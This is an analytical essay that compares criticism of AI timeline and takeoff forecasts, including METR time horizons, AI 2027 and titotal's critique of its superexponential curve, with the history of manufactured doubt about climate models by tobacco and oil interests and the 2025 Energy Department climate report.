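# Criticism of AI takeoff models compared with contrarian attacks on climate models

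## What AI takeoff models and climate models do

A climate model is a computer simulation of the atmosphere, oceans and ice that scientists use to estimate how the Earth will warm as greenhouse gases build up. An AI timeline model forecasts when AI will reach a given ability, such as doing all of an AI company's programming. An AI takeoff model describes how fast AI improves once it does much of its own research. Governments have used climate models for decades. Timeline and takeoff models are newer, come from a handful of small groups, and attract attention mainly because some now forecast very large changes about a year from now.

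Critics of AI takeoff models and of climate models say that the curves reflect the modelers' assumptions. Whether this criticism is equally strong against both depends on what the models do.

### Climate models

A climate model starts from physical laws, chiefly the conservation of energy, mass and momentum and the rules by which gases absorb and emit radiation. Programmers divide the atmosphere and ocean into a three-dimensional grid of cells, commonly about a hundred kilometres across. For each cell, the computer calculates how heat, air and moisture move over a short time step, then repeats the calculation for the next step. In *Introducing AIMIP* (2026), Brian Henn of the research institute Ai2 describes this as predicting the entire globe's weather over and over for decades or centuries of simulated time. The averages and extremes of that weather make up the climate.

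The main input to a climate model is forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused, for example, by added carbon dioxide. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps roughly four extra watts per square metre. The modeller supplies the forcing, and the model calculates the resulting warming. The eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide is called climate sensitivity, and different models give different values for it.

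Some of the difference comes from processes too small for the model's grid. A cloud can be a hundredth the width of a grid cell, so modellers represent clouds with simplified formulas. These contain free parameters, which are numbers the modellers set by fitting or by judgment. Critics are therefore right that climate models are not pure physics.

Scientists check this judgment in two ways. The first is a hindcast, in which they run the model over a past period and compare the result with thermometer and satellite records. AI forecasters call this a backcast. The second is to have many groups run the same experiment. Henn explains that a model intercomparison project sets a standard task and a standard list of outputs so that anyone can compare the results. The largest, the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, has done this for the effects of greenhouse gas emissions. If one group's model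 simulates clouds badly, comparing its results with the other groups' tends to reveal the error.

### Timeline models

Most recent timeline models start from the time horizon, a measurement by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. For example, if an AI succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled human eight hours, its 50% time horizon is eight hours. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, by the blogger foxphilip, gives building a complete software library from scratch as an example of work that takes a person eight hours or more. The AI is usually several times faster than the human, and an eight-hour time horizon does not mean that it can work alone for eight hours.

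METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, falling back on estimates where it has no reliable timings. It runs each AI on each task six times. Then it fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which one can write as

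p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the chance that the AI completes a task of human length t. The number h is the 50% time horizon, since p is one half when t equals h, and k sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve passes through 0.8.

Each AI now has one number, and the next step is to plot those numbers against the dates on which the AIs came out. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the horizon of the best AIs had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and put OpenAI's o3 model at around 110 minutes. The time a quantity takes to double is its doubling time. If it stays constant, growth is exponential, and the wait for any chosen threshold is

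wait = doubling time × log₂(threshold / present horizon)

A working month is about 167 hours, or 91 times o3's horizon, so reaching it takes six and a half doublings. That puts month-long tasks a little under four years after o3 if each doubling takes seven months, or just over two years if each takes four. Progress has followed the faster pace. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Going from a week to a month takes two more doublings, or about seven months if the trend holds.

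To forecast when AI will reach a milestone, a forecaster has to choose the horizon that corresponds to it. One milestone is the superhuman coder in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025. It is an AI that does an AI company's coding far faster and more cheaply than the human staff. A later one is the Automated Coder, an AI that a company would keep for coding even if that meant losing all its human software engineers. No measurement establishes what horizon either would need. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one because a new model had impressed him. On a plain exponential with the four-month doubling time he had just adopted, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

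The same forecasters, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear whether any finite horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder. They now prefer to apply the same method to coding uplift, the factor by which AI help speeds up software engineers. This measure is closer to what they want to predict. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they estimate how long the uplift minus one takes to double and extrapolate until the uplift reaches the level they expect of an Automated Coder.

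### What a takeoff model adds

Extrapolating straight from past progress means assuming that whatever drove it will continue at the same rate. But progress could slow if companies run short of chips, electricity or money, or speed up if AI begins to do a large share of AI research.

Takeoff models are about this second possibility. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, describes a loop in which more capable AIs do research faster, and faster research makes them more capable. In the scenario, this loop takes AI from automated coding to superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task) in about a year.

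The most developed model of the loop is the *AI Futures Model* (2025) from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. It has three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding, and the forecast rests largely on METR's trend. In the second, AI acquires research taste, which is skill at choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. By the end of that stage, human researchers add nothing. In the third, AI improves itself without them. The speed of the last stage depends mostly on which of two effects is stronger. New ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, but AIs also get better at finding them. If the second effect is stronger, each doubling of ability takes less time than the one before, which is superexponential growth. If the first is stronger, the loop weakens and further progress depends on more computing power. The group runs the model many times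 with different values for the uncertain numbers, and the results range from a takeoff of a few months to one that fizzles out.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated how much computation it would take to train something like a human brain and when that much would be available. Its median date for AI with an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution was 2050. Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model kept the computing requirement and added the automation of AI research. With Davidson's settings, it gave 2040 for AI that can do almost everything. *AI 2027* used METR's time horizons instead of a comparison with the brain, and its timeline model gave medians of 2027 to 2028 for the superhuman coder. In December 2025 the AI Futures Model combined timeline and takeoff in one set of equations and moved that milestone to about 2032. Forecasts have since moved earlier again. In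 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect an AI in 2027 that can replace a company's human researchers, and because of that forecast they call for a pause or a marked slowing of frontier AI development.

### Physics on one side, judgment on the other

The main difference is that climate models are based on known physics and decades of forecasts that scientists have been able to check against the weather that followed, while AI timeline and takeoff models are based on a few years of data and many parameters that their builders set using their own judgment.

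Climate models rely on conservation of energy, which would hold even if nobody had ever recorded a temperature. No comparable law determines how fast time horizons must grow, so the trend is supported only by data, and there is little of it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis by the statistician William Fithian, covers 228 tasks and 26 AIs. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of its parameter values have an empirical basis and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". Some of these guesses strongly affect the forecast. In a note for METR on the limits of time horizons, one of the original time-horizon paper's main authors singles out the parameter for how much easier or harder each successive doubling becomes. Changing it can move the first Automated Coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and there is little data to estimate it from. The forecast's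 three-to-five-year shift between April and December 2025 also came mostly from the AI Futures Project's improvements to its equations, and less from new evidence about AI.

A recent experiment in climate science shows why the physics matters. Henn's article reports on models that learned the behaviour of the atmosphere from past observations instead of calculating it from physical laws. They were trained on data from 1979 to 2014 and tested on the following decade. On average climate, they typically beat a conventional model, and the best of them could halve its error. Their performance on the warming trend varied, especially in the test decade, with some doing well and others falling far short. When the researchers abruptly warmed the simulated ocean by two or four degrees, the models' results diverged, and some looked physically impossible. Timeline models are much more like these models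 than like a conventional climate model, because they extend a pattern from past data to forecast an event that lies outside that data.

Outsiders also have less to check in AI forecasting than in climate modelling. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions a simplified version of the AI Futures Model that a METR researcher has published, but the field has nothing as large as the shared climate experiments. Some of the best evidence is private. Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast to 2027 largely because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up.

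None of this means that the AI forecasts are wrong, or that their dates are too early. A model with weak foundations can err in either direction. Less than three months before METR's assessment, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance of the speed-up that the group now infers from that assessment.

"Your model is unreliable" is a better objection to an AI takeoff model than to a climate model. Labels from the climate dispute also need some care when applied to AI. A contrarian is a person who persistently disputes a well-supported scientific consensus, whatever their motive. There is such a consensus on climate, but the AI Futures Project itself says there is nothing close to one on when advanced AI will arrive. A 2023 survey of AI academics gave a median of 2047 or 2116, depending on how the question defined the milestone. Someone who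 rejects a forecast of 2027 may be mistaken, but is not yet a contrarian in this sense.

Manufactured doubt is criticism that someone produces or promotes to delay action, regardless of the evidence, as tobacco companies did over smoking and cancer. The criticism doesn't have to be false. A company that wants to avoid regulation can pay for criticism that happens to be correct, and a critic with no stake can repeat a bad argument for years. So neither the wording of an objection nor the interests of the person who raises it is enough to distinguish scrutiny from manufactured doubt. The distinction is even harder to make with AI takeoff models, because so many of the objections to them have some merit.

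## How doubt about climate models was manufactured

People who liken critics of AI takeoff models to climate contrarians are referring to a history in which an industry learns that researchers have linked its product to serious harm, then pays for criticism of the research. A few people with scientific credentials supply or endorse that criticism and present it to journalists and politicians more than to other scientists. Governments tend to delay action while the argument continues, so the critics don't need to win it. Tobacco and oil companies left documents from almost every step, so historians can check the accusation in detail.

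### The tobacco companies

By late 1953 the American press was reporting evidence that cigarettes were harmful. According to the university web page *Conspiring to Fight Science*, the heads of almost every large cigarette company met at the Plaza Hotel in New York on 14 December and agreed to fight back with a public relations campaign. An industry committee later sent a booklet called *A Scientific Perspective on the Cigarette Controversy* to 176,800 doctors, and another 15,000 copies to editors, reporters, columnists and members of Congress. These figures come from *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), a history by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, as quoted in *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes*.

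The best-known document is a 1969 proposal from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson for advertisements defending smoking. "Doubt is our product," its author wrote, calling doubt the best means of competing with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. But the longer extract in SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* shows that the author also expected a public controversy to give the industry an opening to explain "the real facts about smoking and health", so someone can set out to manufacture doubt and still think that the facts are on their side.

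A 1972 memo is better evidence that the aim was delay. Fred Panzer, who worked in public relations for the industry's Tobacco Institute, told its president that the companies had followed a "holding strategy" for nearly twenty years. The strategy, as SourceWatch quotes the memo, was "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it" and encouraging more research as the only way to settle the matter.

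Oreskes and Conway focus mainly on a small group of experts. Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the National Academy of Sciences, helped the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds distribute research money and co-founded the Marshall Institute, a think tank that later disputed climate science. Fred Singer, another physicist, disputed the evidence on second-hand smoke, acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming in turn. Their credentials were genuine, but according to Oreskes and Conway, they and their colleagues did almost no original research on the questions they disputed.

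### The oil industry's plan

Oil and coal companies adopted similar aims once governments began to discuss limits on emissions. In written testimony to the Senate Budget Committee, the historian of science Geoffrey Supran quotes an Exxon strategy from 1988–89 to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science and a 1991 plan by coal companies and electric utilities to "reposition global warming as theory (not fact)".

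The most detailed plan dates from April 1998, four months after governments agreed the Kyoto treaty on greenhouse gases. Joe Walker of the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, circulated a draft of the *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan* (Walker 1998), which soon leaked. Contributors came from Exxon, Chevron, the utility Southern Company and several think tanks, including the Marshall Institute and Singer's Science and Environmental Policy Project.

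Opponents of the treaty had so far argued mainly about its cost. The drafters thought that this made the United States look selfish and that industry had "ceded the science". Their own scientific case began with the claim that the theory of climate change rested "primarily on forecasting models with a very high degree of uncertainty". They also had a poll of 1,100 "informed Americans", 58% of whom became more likely to oppose the treaty after hearing that some scientists doubted the human role in climate change.

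"Victory" would come when ordinary citizens and the media recognised uncertainties in climate science, and when people who cited the science in favour of the treaty appeared out of touch with reality. To achieve this, the drafters wanted to recruit and train five scientists who had not been prominent in the debate. They budgeted $600,000, not including advertising, for the media campaign, $300,000 for outreach to politicians and schools, and $5 million over at least two years for a "data center" that would offer an alternative to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. They listed five trade associations and their members as possible funders.

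Walker's document is a draft funding proposal, so it is stronger evidence of what these people wanted than of what they later did. It doesn't show that they were lying. They wrote that most "true climate scientists" agreed with them, and they set aside some funds for research. But they proposed to measure progress by the share of news articles that raised questions, the number of radio appearances and the number of teachers reached, none of which would have changed if someone had found a better way to estimate future warming.

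It is harder to show that the campaign caused delay. The United States never ratified the Kyoto treaty, but the Senate had voted 95–0 against any agreement of that kind in July 1997, nine months before Walker circulated the plan. Money and doubt may have hardened that opposition, but they did not create it.

### Exxon's own forecasts

The strongest evidence of bad faith comes from comparing what a company's scientists predicted with what its executives told the public. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, in *Assessing ExxonMobil’s global warming projections* (2023), collected the 16 warming forecasts they could find in Exxon's internal papers and its scientists' journal articles. The forecasts date from 1977 to 2003, and company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of them. These were simple models of the Earth's energy balance, without the three-dimensional grid of a modern climate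 model.

Exxon's forecasts averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, with an uncertainty of 0.04°C. Academic and government models of the period averaged 0.19°C. Ten of Exxon's 16 forecasts agreed with the warming that followed, within the margin of error, while four were too low and two too high.

Supran and colleagues also gave each forecast a skill score, which compares its error with the error of predicting no change. A perfect forecast scores 100%, and a forecast no better than "no change" scores zero. Exxon's own models averaged 72%, or 75% after correcting for the difference between assumed and actual forcing. Independent models averaged 69% on both measures.

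| Question | Company scientists | Company in public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How much warmer is a world with 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide than one with 450? | About 1.3°C (1982) | Unknown, because the models "simply are not that good" (chief executive Rex Tillerson, 2015) |
| When will human-caused warming be detectable? | Around 2000, give or take five years (reports from 1979 to 1985) | Uncertainties still limit any judgment about the human role (2004) |
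| Can models forecast warming? | Yes, with an uncertainty of about 21%, which excludes zero | Projections rest on "completely unproven" models or speculation (chief executive Lee Raymond, 1999) |

The first row is the most damaging, because Tillerson said that nobody could answer a question that Exxon's staff had answered 33 years earlier. The models had large uncertainties, which the company's scientists reported. But the range of forecasts never included "no warming", and the executives spoke as if it did. Five of the twelve documents with forecasts were journal papers, so the science was not entirely secret, but shareholders and newspaper readers were much less likely to see those papers than the speeches and advertisements.

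Two of the three researchers, Supran and Oreskes, disclose that they have given expert help in lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns urging investors to sell their oil shares. That is a reason to check their work, but the case against Exxon rests on the company's own numbers, and the researchers' involvement does not change the temperature record they used to score the forecasts. By the same reasoning, an oil company's money does not make a criticism of climate models false.

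### Five techniques

People who study science denial often sort its arguments into five techniques. All five turn up in attacks on climate models:

- Fake experts are people who speak as authorities without the relevant expertise. Tillerson, an engineer by training, told shareholders in 2013 that climate models were "not competent".
- Logical fallacies are arguments whose conclusion doesn't follow. For example, a contrarian may argue that because models disagree about how much warming to expect, there may be none.
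- Impossible expectations are demands that no forecast could meet, such as refusing to credit a climate model until it can simulate every individual cloud.
- Cherry picking means choosing the evidence that suits the conclusion, such as judging the models by the few years after 1998 in which surface warming seemed to "pause".
- Conspiracy theories explain away the evidence by accusing the people who produce it, as when contrarians allege that modellers rig their results to win grants.

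The list helps readers spot bad arguments, but they need to know the subject before applying it. For example, it is fair to ask for a record of successful forecasts even when the builders of a new AI takeoff model can't yet supply one.

### How much of the criticism concerned models

*Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change* (Coan, Boussalis and colleagues, 2021) measured how often contrarians use each kind of argument. The researchers gathered 255,449 documents that 20 conservative think tanks and 33 contrarian blogs published between 1998 and 2020. Volunteers labelled a sample of paragraphs, with at least three people reading each one. The researchers then used the labels to train a language model, which sorted about 4.6 million more paragraphs. They used five broad categories: warming isn't happening, humans aren't causing it, its effects aren't bad,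 solutions won't work, and climate science or the climate movement is unreliable.

Only about 10% of the think tanks' claims challenged models, data or the scientific consensus, so the share that attacked models was even smaller. From 2005 the think tanks increasingly accused scientists and campaigners of alarmism, bias and corruption. After 2008 they argued most often against climate policy. In the second quarter of 2009, while the House of Representatives was working on a bill to cap emissions, more than 40% of their claims were that such policies would do harm. The timing suggests that they chose arguments to suit pending legislation. The blogs focused more on the science throughout.

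Coan and colleagues also had funding records for 14 of the think tanks. Groups that got more of their money from ten major conservative donors, one of them the ExxonMobil Foundation, devoted a larger share of their claims to attacking science and scientists, and a smaller share to policy. The sample is small, and the correlation doesn't show whether donors paid groups to make these attacks or chose groups that were already making them.

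The researchers did not assess whether the claims were true, and acknowledge that some were. For example, climate models are uncertain, and a paragraph saying so is contrarian only when its author uses that uncertainty to dismiss the rest of climate science. Their classifier could not reliably detect this difference. A 2026 follow-up, *Large language model reveals an increase in climate contrarian speech*, warns that the original classifier suited only texts from known sceptics and might flag ordinary material as contrarian.

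### The 2025 Energy Department report

In 2009 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) determined that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. This endangerment finding was the basis for federal limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles. In 2025 the Trump administration moved to repeal the finding. In late March, Chris Wright, the energy secretary and a former oil company executive, assembled five researchers to write a report on climate science.

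John Christy and Roy Spencer, of the University of Alabama in Huntsville, have worked together for decades on satellite measurements of temperature. Judith Curry is a climatologist, Steven Koonin a physicist and Ross McKitrick an economist. Inside Climate News' *Climate Scientists Look to Fight Back Against DOE’s ‘Antiscientific,’ ‘Deceptive’ Climate Report* reports that Christy and McKitrick had already written papers together disputing the accuracy of climate models, and that Christy, Curry and Koonin had all publicly called for a "red team" to challenge the scientific consensus.

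Wright wrote in his foreword that he chose the five for their "rigor, honesty, and willingness to elevate the debate" and had no control over their conclusions. Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University, replied that "the only way to get this report was to pick these authors". The White House had recently dismissed more than 400 scientists working on the next National Climate Assessment, the government's regular climate review. The five then met in secret at least 18 times, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Trump DOE's Climate Skepticism Effort Violated Federal Law, Judge Rules*.

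Emails that the government later had to release show that officials commissioned the report for use in a repeal that the EPA was already preparing. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law* (2026) quotes several of them. The campaign group was suing the department and chose the extracts. On 19 April an Energy Department official told the five that their "exact charge" was to update the science relevant to the endangerment finding, and that the EPA wanted the document to carry the Energy Department's name. Five days later an official wrote that the "EPA will wait for this work and include it in its rulemaking". The five say that they worked with full independence, and these emails don't contradict that.

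Several members of this group have published on climate for decades, so "fake experts" is the wrong label for them. The problem was how they were selected. If an official picks five qualified people from one end of a field's range of views, the result will misrepresent the field even if all five are honest.

### The report's case against models

*A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Christy, Curry and colleagues, 2025) says that the world's climate models "offer little guidance" on how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. The models' estimates of climate sensitivity range from 1.8°C to 5.7°C, a wider range than in the previous generation. The review also says that models run "hot", with too much warming at the surface and higher up. Christy has long illustrated this claim with a graph comparing models with satellite readings. The review further argues that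 researchers feed the models implausibly high emissions, which is an objection to the inputs rather than to the models.

Some of this is correct. The five critics quote the developers of a German climate model, who wrote that they had matched past warming by "targeting" a sensitivity of about 3°C through the model's treatment of clouds. When a model is tuned to match past warming, reproducing that warming is no longer an independent test of it. But the developers had described the tuning in their own paper, so this limitation was already known.

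Christy and his four colleagues weaken their own conclusion by noting that the IPCC's latest assessment did not rely on model simulations to estimate climate sensitivity. The IPCC used temperature records, evidence from past climates and studies of individual processes, and reached a likely range of 2.5°C to 4.0°C. They accept the top of that range but would lower the bottom to about 1.8°C. Discarding every model would therefore remove most of the disagreement about future warming, leaving only the lower end of the range in dispute.

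The report also has a section on the US Corn Belt, where models reproduce summer temperatures poorly. This matters to farmers, but it is weak evidence about whether the same models get global warming right, because regional climate is harder to simulate than the global average.

### The scientists' review, Curry's reply and Pielke's criticism

The Energy Department published the report on 29 July 2025, the day the EPA announced its plan to repeal the endangerment finding, and invited comments for 30 days. More than 85 scientists used that time to write a 459-page review, *Climate Experts’ Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report* (Dessler and Kopp, 2025). In a summary on the review's website, its editors accuse the five of cherry picking, overemphasising uncertainties and misquoting published research, and compare the approach to the tobacco industry's. The National Academies, which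 advise the government on science, reviewed the evidence separately and concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and that the evidence for it had since grown stronger.

Curry answered on her blog on 2 September, in Curry (2025), *DOE Climate Assessment Report*. She praised the reviewers for "behaving like scientists" but thought their review "didn't land any strong punches", and she would not change any of the report's conclusions. She answered the charge of cherry picking the Corn Belt with "Well yes, this is an economically important region where the models perform poorly." That is a good reason to study the region, but it doesn't answer the charge well, since the reviewers had objected to judging the models by one of their worst regions.

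Curry had a stronger case about warming higher in the atmosphere. The reviewers had written that it was premature to call the models substantially deficient, because the measurements were so uncertain. As Curry pointed out, they had also accepted that models and observations disagree about how warming varies with height, and that nobody has settled why. She had already drafted changes to the sections on tornadoes, hurricanes and the sun in response to outside comments. This counts in favour of her sincerity, because people who manufacture doubt have little reason to make such changes.

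Roger Pielke Jr., who studies science policy and extreme weather, thinks both documents "show how not to do scientific assessment". In *Science is Not Team Sport*, he writes that the Energy Department's report was fairly strong in his own areas, weather extremes and emissions scenarios, and that the reviewers made several false statements there, such as denying that a very high emissions scenario had been the one researchers used most. He thinks the reviewers could not admit that the other side had got anything right because they saw the exercise as a fight over regulation. He also sees no evidence that the administration values climate science.

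Pielke's general complaint is reasonable, but one of his examples is not. The reviewers wrote that the lack of a statistically significant trend does not mean that nothing is changing. Pielke calls this bizarre and cites the IPCC's definition of climate change as a change that scientists can identify. The reviewers are right about the statistics, because a real trend can be too small to detect in a short or noisy record.

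### The courts and the repeal

The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued over how Wright had set up the group. US law requires federal advisory committees to have balanced membership and to work in public. The department disbanded the group, and the Justice Department eventually stopped disputing that the transparency rules had been broken, as E&E News reported in *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*. On 30 January 2026, Judge William Young ruled that the group was an advisory committee and that its formation violated the law.

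Young ruled on procedure and did not decide whether the report's science was right. The secrecy and Wright's motives cannot settle that question either. The emails and the ruling give readers good reason to ask what the five left out, but someone still has to check the claims one at a time, as the reviewers did.

The Environmental Defense Fund counted 22 citations of the report in the EPA's proposal. On 12 February 2026, thirteen days after the ruling, the agency rescinded the endangerment finding and the vehicle standards that depended on it. Within a week, seventeen health and environmental groups challenged the repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington. In June, campaigners filed another suit over the procedure behind the repeal (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process*).

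By mid-August, the appeals court had not set a timetable for arguments on the substance. The delay annoyed supporters of the repeal, including the contrarian site Watts Up With That? (*D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, 2026). They want a final ruling while Trump is still in office. In September, the EPA also repealed most of its carbon limits for power plants. *GHG Standards Repeal* (Johansson, 2026) reports that the court had still not given a final decision on either repeal by early December.

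## The growth curve in AI 2027 and the case against it

The shape of the warming curve in a climate model comes from the model's physics, so a critic who dislikes the result has to dispute part of that physics, such as the treatment of clouds. *AI 2027* had no comparable physics to work from and had to choose the shape of its growth curve.

AI 2027's April 2025 timeline model gave 45% weight to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth and 10% to something slower than exponential. Lifland told AXRP that he thought the trend should probably be superexponential, but he gave the first two similar weight because he wasn't sure there was much evidence for his view and other people disagreed.

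### Deriving the curve

Any curve that grows faster than an exponential is "superexponential." The model's write-up described its curve in a sentence, without an equation: each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, worked out the equation in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, having read both the write-up and the model's code, which is about 300 lines long.

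Let T0 be the length of the first doubling and α the fraction by which each doubling shortens. The first doubling takes T0, the next takes T0(1 − α), the one after that T0(1 − α)², and so on. Adding up n of these gives the time t that n doublings take:

t = T0 · (1 − (1 − α)^n) / α

Turning this around gives the number of doublings completed by time t:

n = ln(1 − αt/T0) / ln(1 − α)

The horizon starts at H0 and doubles n times, so H = H0 · 2^n, which works out as

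H(t) = H0 · (1 − αt/T0)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

The exponent is negative because 1 − α is less than one. As t approaches T0/α, the bracket shrinks towards zero and the horizon goes to infinity. More simply, the next doubling always takes T0 − αt, so with α at 0.1, the doubling time falls by a tenth of a month every month until it reaches zero.

The forecasters started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, with a central estimate of 4.5 months for the first doubling. The table compares their curve with a plain exponential with the same starting point.

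| Months from start | Next doubling takes | Horizon, α = 0.1 | Horizon, plain exponential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.5 months | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 12 | 3.3 months | 1.9 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 24 | 2.1 months | 38 hours | 10 hours |
| 36 | 0.9 months | 9,900 hours | 64 hours |
| 42 | 0.3 months | 14 million hours | 161 hours |
| 45 | none | infinite | 256 hours |

The two curves are hard to tell apart for the first year. After three years, the superexponential curve gives an AI that can do jobs that take a person about five working years, while the other gives one that can do jobs that take a week and a half. After 45 months, the superexponential equation returns complex numbers, which are meaningless as job lengths.

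The curve's reaching infinity is a weaker objection than it seems, because the simulation follows the curve only until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. A formula that eventually breaks down can still be a decent approximation over a short period, as titotal accepts.

The steep climb before that point matters more. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten working years, while Nikola Jurkovic, the other main forecaster, thought a month and a half would be enough. This 80-fold disagreement moves the date by 28 months on the plain exponential, but by less than eight on the superexponential curve. Choosing the superexponential curve therefore hid most of their disagreement about what the milestone requires.

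### Starting from 15 nanoseconds

The curve reaches infinity at T0/α, a date that does not depend on the starting time horizon, H0. A Reddit user tested this by starting the simulation at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. titotal reports that the most common arrival date for the superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026. The median moved to 2035, because more than half of the runs used exponential or slower growth, where the starting point matters a lot.

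Going from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes almost 36 doublings. If each took 4.5 months, these doublings would delay any milestone by more than 13 years. On the superexponential curve, they delay Jurkovic's version of the superhuman coder by only 15 months.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (December 2025) answers this test by arguing that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. The forecasters think that how easy the next doubling is depends on what the AI can already do, so an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon belongs much further back on the same curve, where doublings are slow. With the numbers above, its first doubling would take about 16 years and reaching 15 minutes would take roughly 160, so nobody using the curve this way would forecast a superhuman coder in the 2020s from that start.

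That is a good answer to the nanosecond test, but the forecast still depends almost entirely on T0 and α. METR's measurements give at least a rough value for T0, but there is no comparable measurement of α. The April model nevertheless fixed α at 10% in every run, while drawing most of its other numbers from wide ranges. This was probably the worst choice in the model. With Lifland's ten-year threshold, the curve reaches a superhuman coder after 37 months if α is 10%, 51 months if it is 5%, and 28 months if it is 15%.

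### The arguments for ever-shorter doublings

The write-up gave several reasons to expect superexponential growth even without AI helping with research. Titotal went through them one at a time.

One argument was backwards. The forecasters had noted that companies used to hold finished models for longer before releasing them (a reported seven months for GPT-4, against one month for Grok 3), and took this as a sign that the trend was steeper than it looked. But if two models come out a year apart, and the company finished the older one seven months before release and the newer one a month before, then it finished them 18 months apart, and progress was slower than the release dates suggest. Lifland agreed to delete the argument.

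Another argument for superexponential growth was that progress had recently sped up. METR had found a doubling time of about 3.5 months for 2024–2025, half the long-run figure. Titotal replied that the speed-up could also be a switch to a faster exponential, or a one-off gain from training AIs to work through long tasks. METR itself had raised the second possibility. Titotal also showed that very different curves fit the same few points about equally well. The AI Futures Project now agrees that the speed-up is not strong evidence and says it relies more on conceptual arguments.

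Those arguments are harder to dismiss. The forecasters wrote that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one-hour to one-week tasks, because there are fewer new skills to learn. This fits their curve, since each gap contains roughly six doublings and 0.9 to the sixth power is about a half. Titotal doubted the premise, especially for AIs that learn from huge numbers of examples. An amateur can often get through a week's job by following tutorials and copying code, but there are far fewer examples of year-long projects to learn from.

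In reply, the AI Futures Project developed the idea further. It argued that long projects require planning, breaking the work into parts, noticing mistakes and changing course, and that these skills are reused throughout a project and carry over to others. Short tasks depend more on separate pieces of knowledge. A modest improvement in planning might therefore extend an AI's horizon from 1,000 years to 2,000, while going from one minute to two requires learning many unrelated things.

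This is plausible, and it would explain how the doublings could get so short. In the worked curve, the horizon is doubling every three and a half weeks when it reaches Lifland's ten-year threshold. A company can't add much computing power or data in that time, and the model counts AI's help with research separately, so the gain has to come from something like the general skills that the forecasters describe. But the size of the effect doesn't follow from the argument, so Lifland estimated the relative difficulty of various jumps without looking at what his answers would imply for α. Comparing the jump from one hour to four hours with the jump from one week to four weeks implied that each doubling takes 7% less effort than the last. Comparing the jump from one week to four weeks with the jump from one year to four years implied 30% less.

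So Lifland's own judgment does not support a constant α. He acknowledges that the function is too aggressive at short horizons relative to long ones. He tried others and found none that was about as simple and matched his intuitions better, so the project kept the function and used a central value of 8%. He could hardly have done much better with the evidence available, but the most influential number in the forecast came largely from one programmer's sense of how hard various projects would be.

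The remaining argument is that the horizon must eventually become infinite. If an AI is better than people at coding tasks of every length, its success rate doesn't fall below 80% at any length. Exponential growth can't take the horizon to infinity in finite time. METR's original time-horizon paper had made the same point.

The forecasters were reluctant to rely on this in April 2025 because METR grades AIs on whether they succeed, not on whether they outperform a person. If success keeps falling as tasks get longer, the horizon stays finite. Titotal added that a task at an infinite horizon would take a human infinite time to finish, which makes little sense as a forecast.

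By December the AI Futures Project had become more confident, and it attributed part of the disagreement to definitions. It counts an AI's horizon as infinite if the AI, given working time and computing power in proportion to a task's length, can do whatever a person could do with enough time. The AI doesn't have to solve problems that no human could. Lifland imagines human coders running at 100 times normal speed. If a coder has even a 2% chance of success on one attempt, and can tell when an attempt has worked, then 100 attempts give a success rate of 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Such a coder would meet the 80% success threshold on tasks of any length where those conditions hold.

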